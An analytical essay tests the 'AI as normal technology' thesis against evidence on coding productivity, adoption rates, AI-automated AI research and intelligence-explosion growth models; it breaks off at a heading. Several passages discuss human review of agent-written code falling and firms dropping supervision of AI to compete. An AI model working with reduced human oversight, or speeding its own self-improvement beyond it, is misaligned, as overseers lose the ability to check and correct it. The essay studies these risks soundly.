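Writing code was never most of the job for many engineers. A 2019 paper about 6,000 developers at Microsoft reviewed earlier studies and found that coding took between 9% and 61% of a developer's time. If coding takes a share c of the time and AI makes it instant, a developer can produce at most

1 / (1 − c)

times as much as before. At 9% this is 1.1 times, and at 61% it is about 2.6 times.

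They think deciding is hard to automate because it depends on what users need, what the market wants and what the organisation is trying to do. They accept that AI will take over more and more decisions. But once every firm can hand a particular decision to AI, making that decision well no longer gives any firm an advantage, and people move on to harder ones. They see no end to this because software keeps getting more complex. Delivery stays human, they argue, because somebody has to be responsible for it. Today's AI makes too many mistakes to work unsupervised on important software, and if it stopped making them, societies could still use law and professional standards to keep people in charge. They compare the future engineer to a crane operator, who controls a machine that does the lifting.

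### Can AI take the outer layers too?

Critics reply that deciding and checking are also tasks that AI can learn. A manager choosing between two designs weighs evidence, and an engineer reviewing a program looks for errors. AI already does both to some extent. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?* cites an interview in which Narayanan himself describes a future where chief executives could leave most or all of their big decisions to AI. The critic questions how normal such a technology would be.

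Narayanan and Kapoor can answer that the chief executive would still be accountable. That is true legally, but a person who approves whatever the machine recommends does little to restrain it. Their claim that decisions keep moving upward also depends on people always being better than AI at the next decision up. People stayed ahead of earlier tools, but those tools could not make decisions of this kind at all, so the history gives little guidance.

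Newman reduces their whole position to a prediction and a choice. The prediction is that there is no fast route to AI so general and intelligent that past technologies stop being a guide. The choice is that people will keep supervising AI even when doing so becomes expensive. But a firm that stops supervising its AI can sell its product sooner and for less, and its competitors may feel they have to follow.

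*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) provides some evidence about whether people are still checking code, based on public software projects from 224 organisations that work on AI. By the end of the period studied, at least 17% of proposed code changes showed traces of AI. A second person reviewed about 80% of the changes without such traces, the same share as in early 2024. The review rate for changes with traces of AI was typically about 8 points lower, but this gap disappears when contributors are weighted more equally. Developers who run fleets of agents are the exception. Other people reviewed about half of these developers' changes in early 2024, but the share later fell below 30%.

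Most programmers still have their work checked, though those who have automated the most have it checked the least. Narayanan and Kapoor think badly supervised agents make the news because they are rare and shocking. They may be right about banks and hospitals, but poor supervision could become common in software if fleets of agents become the usual way to write it. Human approval isn't always necessary, since an automated test may catch a fault that a tired reviewer misses.

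Another complaint is that nothing could refute the thesis, not even a breakthrough. Narayanan and Kapoor call its core "almost tautological", meaning that many readers find it obviously true. oliviahelens notes that their account of future work excludes superintelligent AI, a concept they find incoherent as people usually describe it. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

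But some of their predictions could be proved wrong. In 2025 they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections, because people are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict. Ben Wilson compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, whereas in spring 2025 they had led by 20 points. A tie is consistent with the prediction, but it will have been wrong if AI systems now clearly outperform the professionals. Their claim that AI will not replace software engineers can also be tested, and there is already a good deal of evidence on it.

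### From lines of code to finished software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the largest website for storing and sharing code, and compared three kinds of AI tool. Autocomplete suggests the next lines as a person types. An interactive agent edits files and runs programs while the developer watches. An autonomous agent works on a task alone and returns the finished changes.

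They measured output at six stages, from lines of code to releases. Developers write lines of code in files and save related changes together as a commit. They then submit a pull request, which asks colleagues to review the changes and add them to a project. The project may then publish a release, a numbered version for people to use. The table shows the effect of each tool 21 to 30 weeks after a developer adopted it.

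| Output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three added together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% | +658% | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% | +52% | 3.9 times |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +34% | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +72% | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +14% | 1.5 times |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | Not measured | 1.3 times |

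Journalists and commentators have taken different numbers from this table. MIT Sloan reported the combined figures for commits and releases, up to 180% more coding activity and 30% more releases. Quartz (2026) reported the figures for interactive agents alone, 741% more lines and 20% more releases. Narayanan and Kapoor paired the eightfold increase in lines for interactive agents with the combined 30% increase in releases. The combined figure for lines is a 17-fold increase, which would have supported their point more strongly.

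The combined column is also less reliable than it looks. The researchers calculated it by adding the effect on developers who adopted autocomplete in 2022 to the effects on developers who adopted agents in 2025. They didn't measure any group that went from no AI to all three tools.

Developers tend to adopt a new tool when they are about to be busy, which could make any tool seem to increase their output. To account for this, the researchers matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, when fewer people had access to AI. They also applied the method to two tools without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, and Docker, a popular packaging tool, had an effect of 23%, far below the 109% for interactive agents, so the agents' effect on commits is hard to explain as just a spurt of activity. Their effect on releases deserves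 more caution because it is about the same size as Docker's effect on commits.

The percentages are averages across developers, and occasional programmers gained the most. Interactive agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active. If one developer goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another goes from 100 to 110, their average gain is 55%, but together they produce only 11% more.

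Other researchers have found smaller gains, often with older tools. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a program to recognise AI-written code and applied it to 30 million commits by about 160,000 developers. They estimate that AI wrote 29% of new functions in the programming language Python in the United States. Utrecht University reports that this raised productivity by only 3.6% by the end of 2024, and that all the gain went to experienced programmers, although beginners used AI more. Demirer and colleagues cite a 2025 randomised trial in which agents made experienced developers 19% slower.

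### Why more code brings few extra releases

To explain why the gains shrink, Demirer and colleagues treat each step as a combination of two inputs, the output of the previous step and the human work of this one. If the previous step produces A times as much and people do the same amount of work as before, output at this step grows by a factor of

[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) / σ.

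Here θ measures how much the step depends on its input, and σ measures how easily more input can make up for a lack of human work. The values that best fit the autocomplete figures are θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3. A low σ means the step needs input and human work in nearly fixed proportions, like cars and drivers.

From the 228% increase in lines, the formula predicts 54% more files, then 30% more commits, then 9% more releases. The measured increases were 51%, 36% and 10%. If AI could write unlimited code for free, A would be infinite and the number of files would grow by a factor of 0.25^(−1/3), or 1.59. Repeating the calculation through the remaining steps gives 9.5% more releases, hardly more than the 9% predicted for autocomplete. In this model, by 2022 better code-writing could barely increase releases any further.

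That result supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view of the middle layer. But interactive agents raised releases by 20%, about twice the model's limit for a tool that only writes code. The most likely explanation is that they also help with later steps, for instance by summarising changes for a reviewer. Autonomous agents also submit pull requests themselves, which is probably why they affect pull requests more than commits. Demirer and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck is moving towards the customer as AI improves, as the critics would predict. So far it has moved only a short way, and the model is too simple to show where it will stop.

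Customer demand may also be a bottleneck. Developers released between 30,000 and 50,000 new iPhone apps a month from 2023 to early 2025, and about 100,000 in April 2026. New Android apps rose from 42,000 a month in January 2025 to about 60,000, and new Chrome extensions more than doubled from their 2023 level. Yet the total use of each month's new releases in their first three months did not rise in any of the three stores. Over 2025, the share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%.

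Demirer and colleagues infer that the extra apps have brought consumers little benefit, which may go slightly too far. If 21% of 40,000 apps are rated by at least ten people, that is 8,400 apps, while 14% of 100,000 is 14,000, so the number of apps with a small audience may well have grown. Three months is also a short time for a new app to become known. The stores also leave out software that companies write for themselves, where much of the benefit could be.

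### One company's order to double output

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), by He and colleagues, covers a company that told its 802 developers to double their output with AI. They did so by the company's own measure, accepted pull requests per engineer, which rose to 2.31 times its earlier level. Among the 564 developers with at least three active months, the increase was about 1.7 times. The share of changes later reversed did not rise, so the extra work was apparently not much worse.

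The cost rose much faster than the output. Spending on AI tools per pull request increased more than tenfold, so total spending on the tools rose at least 17-fold. This leaves out one of the main tools and the time people spent reviewing. Whether the doubling was worth the money depends on the size of the original bill and the value of the extra changes, and a count of pull requests shows neither. If a company rewards people for pull requests, they also have a reason to split their work into more of them.

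This company avoided much of the usual delay because its managers ordered everyone to change at once. But in He and colleagues' analysis, the order itself explains little of the gain. Output rose when a developer started using AI and kept rising with use. If experience caused the continued rise, new users elsewhere will also need time to catch up. But the tools were improving during the same months, and the researchers treat the link with experience only as an association.

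### Programmers' jobs

The number of software engineers employed by American companies is still growing. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a paper by Federal Reserve economists, who estimate that it has grown about 3 percentage points a year more slowly since ChatGPT appeared than it would have without AI. After three years, that gap means about 9% fewer jobs than there would otherwise have been. The estimate leaves out the self-employed, including programmers who started their own businesses.

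Layoffs are a poor measure of AI's effect on employment. Firms that need fewer people usually slow their hiring, which costs less than dismissing workers and keeps experienced staff. Executives also have reasons to blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway. In a survey of over 1,000 executives for *Harvard Business Review*, 21% said they had made large staff cuts in anticipation of AI, and only 2% said they had done so because of AI they were already using.

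In March 2025 New York State added a box to its compulsory layoff notices for employers to tick if AI was a cause. By late May 2026 one company had ticked it, for 46 workers out of about 25,000. These notices are better evidence than a press release, but an employer may prefer not to tell the government that it has replaced people with software, and they don't cover jobs that nobody filled.

Narayanan and Kapoor think demand for engineers may even increase. When software gets cheaper, people buy more of it, and somebody has to decide what to build and deliver it. If AI halves the human work in each program, employment rises only if people want more than twice as much software. Demand for software has grown faster than programmers' productivity since the 1950s, whereas demand for food fell behind farmers' productivity because people can eat only so much. The flat use of new apps suggests that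 consumers may be nearing a limit on software too. Businesses could still want far more, since they have many small jobs that were never worth a programmer's time.

The slower job growth is consistent with absorption across the profession as a whole. It may feel different to a graduate who can't find a first job, because firms that adjust by hiring fewer people put most of the burden on those who have not yet started their careers.

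### The wider economy

Most industries are well behind software. The September 2025 Anthropic Economic Index report, by Appel and colleagues, cites a US Census Bureau survey in which the share of firms using AI to produce goods or services rose from 3.7% in autumn 2023 to 9.7% in August 2025. If adoption follows a logistic curve, those figures give a growth rate r of about 0.54 a year. At that rate, a technology would spread from 10% to 90% of firms in about eight years, whereas electric power took 31 years to spread that much in American factories.

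The comparison overstates AI adoption relative to electricity. The Census Bureau counts a firm as a user if it used AI for anything in production over the previous two weeks, while the electricity figures measure the share of machine power that was electric. Under a similar definition, a factory with one electric lamp would have counted as a user of electricity.

The Anthropic Economic Index also tracks how people use the company's model, Claude. Between the end of 2024 and August 2025, the share of conversations in which users handed over a whole task with little discussion rose from 27% to 39%. Businesses that connected Claude to their own software delegated tasks in 77% of cases. This suggests that users were giving AI more responsibility within months, faster than a theory of slow learning would predict. But the data cover only one company's customers, who had already chosen to use AI.

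National productivity figures are too noisy to show much yet. By the first official estimate, American output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2025 but was only 1.9% higher than a year earlier. The Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City has found that AI adoption explains little of the overall shift in productivity. That would be expected if AI affected only a few per cent of working hours, but it could also reflect the dip at the start of a J-curve. Weak figures therefore do not show that AI will have little effect later.

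Strong productivity figures would also be ambiguous, because in the first few years a temporary rise in growth looks much the same as a lasting one. In *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025) distinguish technologies that raise the level of productivity once from those that keep it growing faster. The light bulb raised growth while people were buying bulbs, and growth fell back once everyone had them. If AI has the same kind of effect, making the economy 10% more productive over ten years, it would add about one percentage point a year to growth for that decade and nothing afterwards. Dynamos had a longer effect because they led to further inventions, and microscopes because they helped scientists make discoveries.

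### Signs of unusual speed

Measured by number of users, generative AI has spread faster than the personal computer or the internet did. Narayanan and Kapoor object that people use it for only a few hours, and that the comparison is unfair because computers were expensive while chatbots cost little or nothing. But a low price is a real reason for a technology to spread quickly.

Revenue is a better measure of commitment than the number of users, because people don't keep paying for something they never use. OpenAI and Anthropic ended 2025 with combined revenue of roughly $30 billion a year, by their own figures. Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, put the total at $100 billion by July 2026 in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Revenue had more than tripled in about seven months. At that pace, it would pass the size of the American economy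 in less than three years, so growth has to slow soon, but we can't tell from the trend alone whether it will slow at $200 billion or at $5 trillion.

AI companies' revenue is also imperfect evidence of output, because it measures what customers spend on AI rather than what they produce with it. At the company that ordered its developers to double their output, spending on AI grew many times faster than the work did. A hundred billion dollars is about 0.1% of the world's yearly output, and some of it pays for experiments that will fail.

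Todd compared 18 months of forecasts about AI with what happened and found that almost everyone had underestimated its progress. Superforecasters, who forecast to a professional standard, and the general public underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. The superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of 2026. Todd had predicted that AI would solve 32% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but models had reached 94% by September.

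These results are strong evidence against the view that AI will stop improving soon, but weaker evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because test scores belong to the first of their stages and revenue mostly to the second and third. Still, people who underestimated both should be less sure of their forecasts for the fourth stage. Eighteen months is a short period, though, and forecasters who guessed too low during a boom may guess too high after it.

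### How to tell slow diffusion from the start of a fast rise

Hours of use would be a better measure of AI's spread than the number of users. Suppose AI was used in 2% of working hours in 2024 and will eventually be used in all of them. If it spreads as electric power did in factories, with r = 0.14, the share will be 2.6% after two years and 3.9% after five. If it spreads at the rate in the Census Bureau's survey, with r = 0.54, the share will be 5.7% after two years and 23% after five. The August 2024 survey could only place the share between 0.5% and 3.5%, a range about as wide as the difference between the two paths after two years. A second survey of the same quality might therefore not have shown which path AI was on by 2026, but one in 2029 almost certainly would.

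The timing of gains can also help show where they come from. If users gain mainly by learning and reorganising, their output should rise gradually after they adopt AI, whether or not developers release a new model. If they gain mainly from better models, output should jump when a new model comes out. Demirer and colleagues studied people who adopted Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, within three weeks of its release. The effect on their commits levelled off for months, then rose sharply after Anthropic released a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, in November 2025. Early users of autocomplete in 2022, whose model did not change, showed no such rise.

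This is evidence for the faster view, because a new model reaches every user at once and nobody has to redesign a factory first. But it concerns commits, which are an early step in producing software. A better test would measure whether releases, and people's use of them, also jump when a new model appears. Narayanan and Kapoor's account implies that releases and use should barely change, since even instant and perfect execution would differ only slightly from the present. If both do jump, and hiring slows further at the same time, AI will have started to take over deciding and delivering as well.

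## How AI could remove the delays that slowed earlier technologies

People had to redesign factories around the electric motor, but capable AI might do much of the comparable work itself. It could study how a firm operates, write the software that connects a model to the firm's records, draft new procedures and train the staff. AI would then supply much of its own complementary investment, so the forty years electricity took would be a poor guide to how long AI will take.

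In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner also expects "drop-in remote workers", AI agents that a firm could take on much as it takes on a new employee. Firms had to do a lot of custom work to make the models of 2024 useful, and he thinks better models will make this work unnecessary before most firms have finished it. Many firms would then go straight from hardly using AI to using very capable AI, so the economic effect could come suddenly.

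In their AI Snake Oil essay, Kapoor and Narayanan are extremely sceptical that such agents would let a firm skip testing them and fitting them into its routines. AI can do part of that work, such as writing the tests. But a firm tests an AI system to find out whether it can rely on the system, and it can't learn that by asking the system itself.

### The earlier delays one by one

Delays in design and training look easiest to shorten. Engineers had to learn electric factory design one site at a time, but a lesson that developers build into an AI model reaches every user the day the model is released. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on the company's own use of AI, gives a small example of AI taking over the teaching. Several teams used to hold office hours for researchers who had problems with their experiments, but attendance fell during 2026, and one team has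 stopped holding them.

AI can also fix neglected problems that make systems hard to use. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude made more than 800 fixes in April 2026 that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years, so in practice nobody would have done it.

Existing equipment is a harder problem. A better designer would not have persuaded owners to scrap steam-powered factories that still worked. AI could remove this delay by making it cheap to start rival firms with no old equipment or habits. Anthropic believes that a company of 100 people can increasingly do the work of 1,000, although it gives no data. If it is right, AI can spread even if old firms don't reorganise, because new ones will take their customers. This should happen sooner in accountancy, where a new firm can rent computers,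 than in steelmaking, where it has to build a steelworks.

AI can do less to shorten the wait for results. A five-year survival rate takes five years to measure, however good the researcher is. Better predictions could spare doctors some failed trials. Simulations can replace some tests, but Waymo's engineers still had to find many problems on real roads. Anthropic concedes that more intelligence "can't learn what a drug does over decades of use" or hold an election sooner than the constitution allows.

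People also have to agree to a change. AI could draft a law firm's policy on client documents in minutes, but the partners, their insurers and their clients would still have to accept it. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that AI's ability to outperform a medical researcher depends partly on whether society lets it run large experiments on people, which they think society should not allow. Competition may speed up these decisions, or faster change may frighten people into stricter rules.

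### What the slow steps do to the total

Even if coding became instant, the rest of the job would limit programmers' output, and a more general formula covers work that AI merely speeds up. Suppose AI makes a share s of the work k times faster and leaves the rest unchanged. A job that used to take one year now takes 1 − s years for the unchanged part and s/k years for the rest, so

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − s) + s/k).

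Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law, after Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors speed up only the part of a calculation that can be split among them. The table gives the overall speed-up.

| Share of the work that AI speeds up | That share 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

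If AI speeds up only half of the work, making that half 100 times faster instead of 10 raises the overall speed by only about 9%. But if AI makes tasks 100 times faster, extending it from 90% to 99% of the work multiplies the overall speed by more than five. Progress could therefore look disappointing for years while AI takes over most of a job, then become very fast as it takes over the last few tasks. Sceptics and enthusiasts can agree on this arithmetic and still disagree about whether AI will ever do those last tasks.

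The formula also applies to adoption. Suppose a hospital needs ten years to adopt a technology, with six years for planning, software and training and four for trials and approvals. If AI makes the first part 100 times faster, adoption takes just over four years, which still gives regulators time to act.

Organisations can also change the step that slows them down. At Anthropic, human review became a bottleneck as engineers produced more code, so an AI reviewer now reads every proposed change before it is added to the codebase. When Anthropic tested this reviewer on old changes, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of the company's chatbot website. The AI reviewer helps people review code but doesn't yet replace them.

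### When AI does the research

AI research has a feedback that hospitals lack, because its product can do more AI research. Economists describe research with equations such as

dA/dt = c × R^a × A^b

where A is the level of the technology, dA/dt is how fast it rises, R is the research effort and c is a constant. For AI, A could be the amount of useful work that software gets from a given amount of computing power. The exponent a describes the effect of adding researchers. It is usually below 1, because twice as many people duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent b describes how earlier discoveries affect later ones. It is positive if old discoveries provide tools for new ones, and negative if researchers have already made the easy discoveries.

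When people do the research, R depends on budgets and on the number of trained scientists, so it rises slowly. When AI does it, better software lets the same computers run more AI researchers. If R grows in step with A, we can replace R with A, and the equation becomes

dA/dt = c × A^(a + b).

If a + b is 1, A grows exponentially. If a + b is above 1, each doubling takes less time than the last, and A would become infinite after 1 / (c × (a + b − 1)) years, starting from A = 1. At a + b = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, as in the explosive version of Good's argument. The table shows A when it starts at 1 and initially grows at a rate of 50% a year.

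| a + b | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 4 years | After 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.3 | 4 | 6 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.7 | 7 | 20 |
| 1.2 | 1.7 | 3.1 | 13 | 98 |
| 1.5 | 1.8 | 4.0 | Infinite | Infinite |

Real software has physical limits, so an infinite value only means that growth becomes very fast until something stops it. After one year the four cases are almost the same, and no one could tell them apart with current measurements.

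Researchers often combine the exponents into r = a / (1 − b), roughly the number of times A doubles when research effort doubles once. If b is below 1, growth explodes when r is above 1. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues, implies an r of about 0.3 for the American economy and about 5 for computer chips. In 2024, Tamay Besiroglu, Ege Erdil and Anson Ho estimated r for several kinds of software, with values from about 0.8 for a chess program to about 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. For AI software, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden used a central value of 1.2 in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* (2025), with a range from 0.4 to 3.6 that includes both explosion and slowdown.

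These estimates also make an explosion look too likely if AI researchers need more computing power for their experiments. Suppose a is 0.6 and b is 0.5, which gives an r of 1.2. If AI labour makes up only 60% of the research input and the supply of computers stays fixed, the exponent on A falls from 1.1 to 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.5, or 0.86, and there is no explosion. Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four AI companies in 2025 to estimate how easily labour can replace computing power in AI research. One method suggested that it could do so easily, and another that it could hardly do so at all.

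### Growth modes, AI workers and weak links

Davidson, who studies the effects of advanced AI, expects the change to be fast but not instant. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says about Takeoff Speeds* (2023), his median estimate was that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20% of cognitive work, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of it. He counted a task only if firms could profitably switch it to AI with less than a year of reorganising, so his model allows for some complementary investment. He and Houlden later estimated that, once AI has automated AI research, there is about a 60% chance that the field will make more than three years of progress in one year, and about a 20% chance that it will make more than ten.

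Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, looks for precedents across human history. By his figures, the human economy doubled about every 250,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 900 years under farming and every 15 years under industry. Farming made growth about 280 times faster, and industry made it another 60 times faster. A third change of similar size would shorten the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. These changes are a reminder that the present growth rate is not fixed. But two changes are very few to extrapolate from, and output before farming is mostly a guess.

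In *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023), Erdil and Besiroglu gave a reason to expect such a change. Investors can double the number of machines but not the number of workers, so each extra machine adds less. If AI can do all the work, investors can double the labor too, and output doubles even without new inventions. New inventions then make growth accelerate. Erdil and Besiroglu examined nine objections, including regulation and physical bottlenecks, and thought most were unlikely to be decisive. They concluded that it was plausible for growth to become about ten times faster than today's, but that high confidence was not justified.

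This argument holds only if AI workers are used throughout the economy, not just in laboratories. Erdil and Matthew Barnett have since argued that most of AI's value will come from automating ordinary jobs, with research contributing much less. If they are right, even explosive growth would depend on the firms and laws that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to slow it down.

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, thinks of the economy as a chain that is only as strong as its weakest links. If people need software, buildings and medical care in roughly fixed proportions, unlimited software can't make up for a shortage of buildings. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), Jones and Christopher Tonetti built this idea into a growth model and fitted it to American data. Automation makes growth accelerate in their model, but output is only 4% higher in 2040 and 19% higher in 2060 than it would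 have been without the acceleration.

Jones and Tonetti fitted their model to machines that left many tasks to people, so it is a good guide if AI does the same, but a poor one if AI and robots learn to do nearly everything within a few years. Erdil and Besiroglu's conclusion has the opposite weakness, since it depends on AI replacing human labour broadly. Much of the disagreement is therefore about the share s in the bottleneck formula and how soon it approaches 100%.

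### What the laboratories have measured

AI laboratories have begun to publish evidence about this share for their own research. OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) covers research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. In October, agents completed an estimated 46% of these without help, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users.

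The rise is fast, and it may understate the improvement, because researchers tend to hand over harder work as agents get better. But a 46% success rate is too low for long projects. Ten such tasks in a row would all succeed only about 0.04% of the time if nobody stepped in. The real odds are better because agents can check their work and try again, but in the September report, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention. High-level planning made up very little of the agents' work.

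AI labour also costs money. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices in October, or about $550,000 over a working year. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the heaviest users used $23,000 of AI a day. By mid-August, OpenAI's agents were working 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. The company warns that as AI takes over other tasks, the tasks that are hardest to automate and the supply of computing power will become the important bottlenecks.

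Choosing what to research is probably one of those tasks, and Anthropic has tested it in two ways. In the first test, AI agents studied whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined running time, for about $18,000. But people chose the problem and the scoring, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

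In the second test, Anthropic looked at 129 moments when a researcher had made a wrong choice. Another AI model judged that Claude suggested a better next step 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% for the best model the previous November. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, Claude's suggestion was better only about 20% of the time. Claude would therefore be useful as a second opinion, but these results do not show that it could direct research alone.

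METR, a research group that tests AI systems, has tried to measure the overall effect. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's news summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), gives the main estimate as 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the tests gave 1.1 to 2.9 times, and including other companies' models gave 1.4 times.

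METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. If the pace doubled, it would have risen by 20% without AI, so AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast (2 / 1.2). Anthropic's staff gave a much higher estimate for their own work in March 2026, when the median answer among 130 researchers was that AI let them produce about four times as much. Both figures can be right if AI speeds up only part of the work. By the bottleneck formula, if AI makes half of the work four times faster, the overall speed-up is 1.6.

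*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That extrapolation goes well beyond the data, because a single doubling of the pace does not show whether the next one will come sooner. AI progress also sped up in 2024 for a different reason, a new way of training models. Epoch AI, a research group, found that the best score on its index of AI capabilities had been rising by 6 points a year. After developers introduced models that reason before they answer, it rose at a constant 14 points a year.

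Outsiders cannot check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could help competitors.

By contrast, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of its own AI research, although AI had automated some parts of it. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The new model scored above the steady upward trend in Google's internal measure of capability, and Google attributed this to more computing power and organisational investment.

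A few weeks later, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains. The headline of *Gemini为什么突然又行了？* (2026), by the Chinese outlet DeepTech深科技, gave it as the reason for Gemini's recovery. Kavukcuoglu may have meant only that AI helps to build its successors, which Google's report also accepts. He also had a recovery to explain, since the research firm SemiAnalysis had written in August that DeepMind was no longer a leading laboratory. The October report is better evidence because it describes measurements, but it can't rule out a change since then.

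The technology writer Ramez Naam thinks popular AI forecasts rely too much on tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with company data on the length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time. Extrapolating from test scores gives 26.7 hours for the best models of September 2026, but OpenAI's figures for its own work give about 12 minutes, and Google's give about 9. Test tasks have clear answers, while real tasks are often vague or depend on things that nobody wrote down.

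Naam is right about the gap, but 80% is a very high standard for real work. If 15% of the tasks were impossible, an agent would have to succeed at 94% of the rest to reach it. Company figures are also more relevant than test scores to whether AI can take over research. They show AI doing a growing share of the work at OpenAI and Anthropic, while people still do the parts that limit total output. That supports a moderate acceleration and leaves open whether an explosion will follow.

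### Models that never go on sale

If a laboratory keeps its best model to itself, customers cannot slow AI down in the way Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. Some were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic replied that keeping a model inside a company does not make it safe.

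AI companies already use their models before the public can. If a company releases each model six months after its staff get it, and its internal research doubles in speed, the public will be behind by a year's progress at the old rate. If research runs at five times the speed, the gap will be two and a half years' progress. Public products might keep improving smoothly while the company's private lead grew much larger.

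A company could also sell what its model produces instead of the model itself. A manufacturer that buys a finished chip design only has to adapt to the new chip, without training its staff to use AI or deciding how far to trust it. Some delays would remain, because a drug company would still need clinical trials for a molecule that a private model had designed. Software, financial trading and further AI research would face far fewer delays. A government could also become the only customer, as the American government was for the atomic bomb.

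A laboratory also has reasons not to keep its best model private. Customers pay for its computers, and if it sells only its second-best model, it may lose them to a rival that sells its best. Any computer running an AI researcher is unavailable to paying users. A private model also gets no feedback from outside users. This is a serious handicap for a model that gives medical advice, but a smaller one for a model that writes and tests AI software, because the laboratory's own researchers use it.

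Surveys of how many firms use AI, or for how many hours, would miss most of this, because a few thousand employees hardly affect a national average. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, calls AI's effect on AI research the most relevant early sign of rapid gains. It recommends that laboratories track this effect in a standard, shareable form, because at present each chooses what to measure and publish. It also suggests that planners rethink any assumption of slow progress if AI substantially automates more than half of AI research.

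## How harm can arrive before a technology is widely adopted

National surveys of AI use would also miss most of the people who could do harm with it. One person using a technology can be enough to affect safety, though its effect on economic output depends on millions of ordinary users. A criminal who uses AI to break into a hospital's computers doesn't have to retrain staff, get a regulator's approval or find customers. The hospital, however, has to test every security update before installing it, because a faulty one could stop its scanners.

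Suppose N people can use a technology, a fraction w of them want to cause a disaster with it, and each of those has a chance s of succeeding in a given year. If they act independently, the chance of at least one disaster in the year is about

1 − exp(−N × w × s).

If a technology has a billion users and one in ten million of them wants to cause a disaster, 100 users are dangerous. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of succeeding in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster that year is about 10%. If better tools raise each person's chance to one in fifty, the risk rises to about 86%, even if everybody else uses the technology exactly as before. These numbers are invented, but they show why productivity statistics can't be used to judge whether a technology is safe.

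In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor accept that an attacker can do harm without going through the slow process of organisational adoption. Their case for safety rests on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more, known as the offence-defence balance, and on how well society prepares. Their main example is software that searches other software for flaws. Such programs have been far better than people at this for years, and anyone can download them, but they became mainly defensive tools because defenders have fuller access to their own systems.

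That advantage helps only if defenders can repair what they find. A company with a 99% chance of fixing each of 100 flaws in time has only a 37% chance of fixing them all (0.99^100), and an attacker may need only one unfixed flaw.

### Thompson's objection

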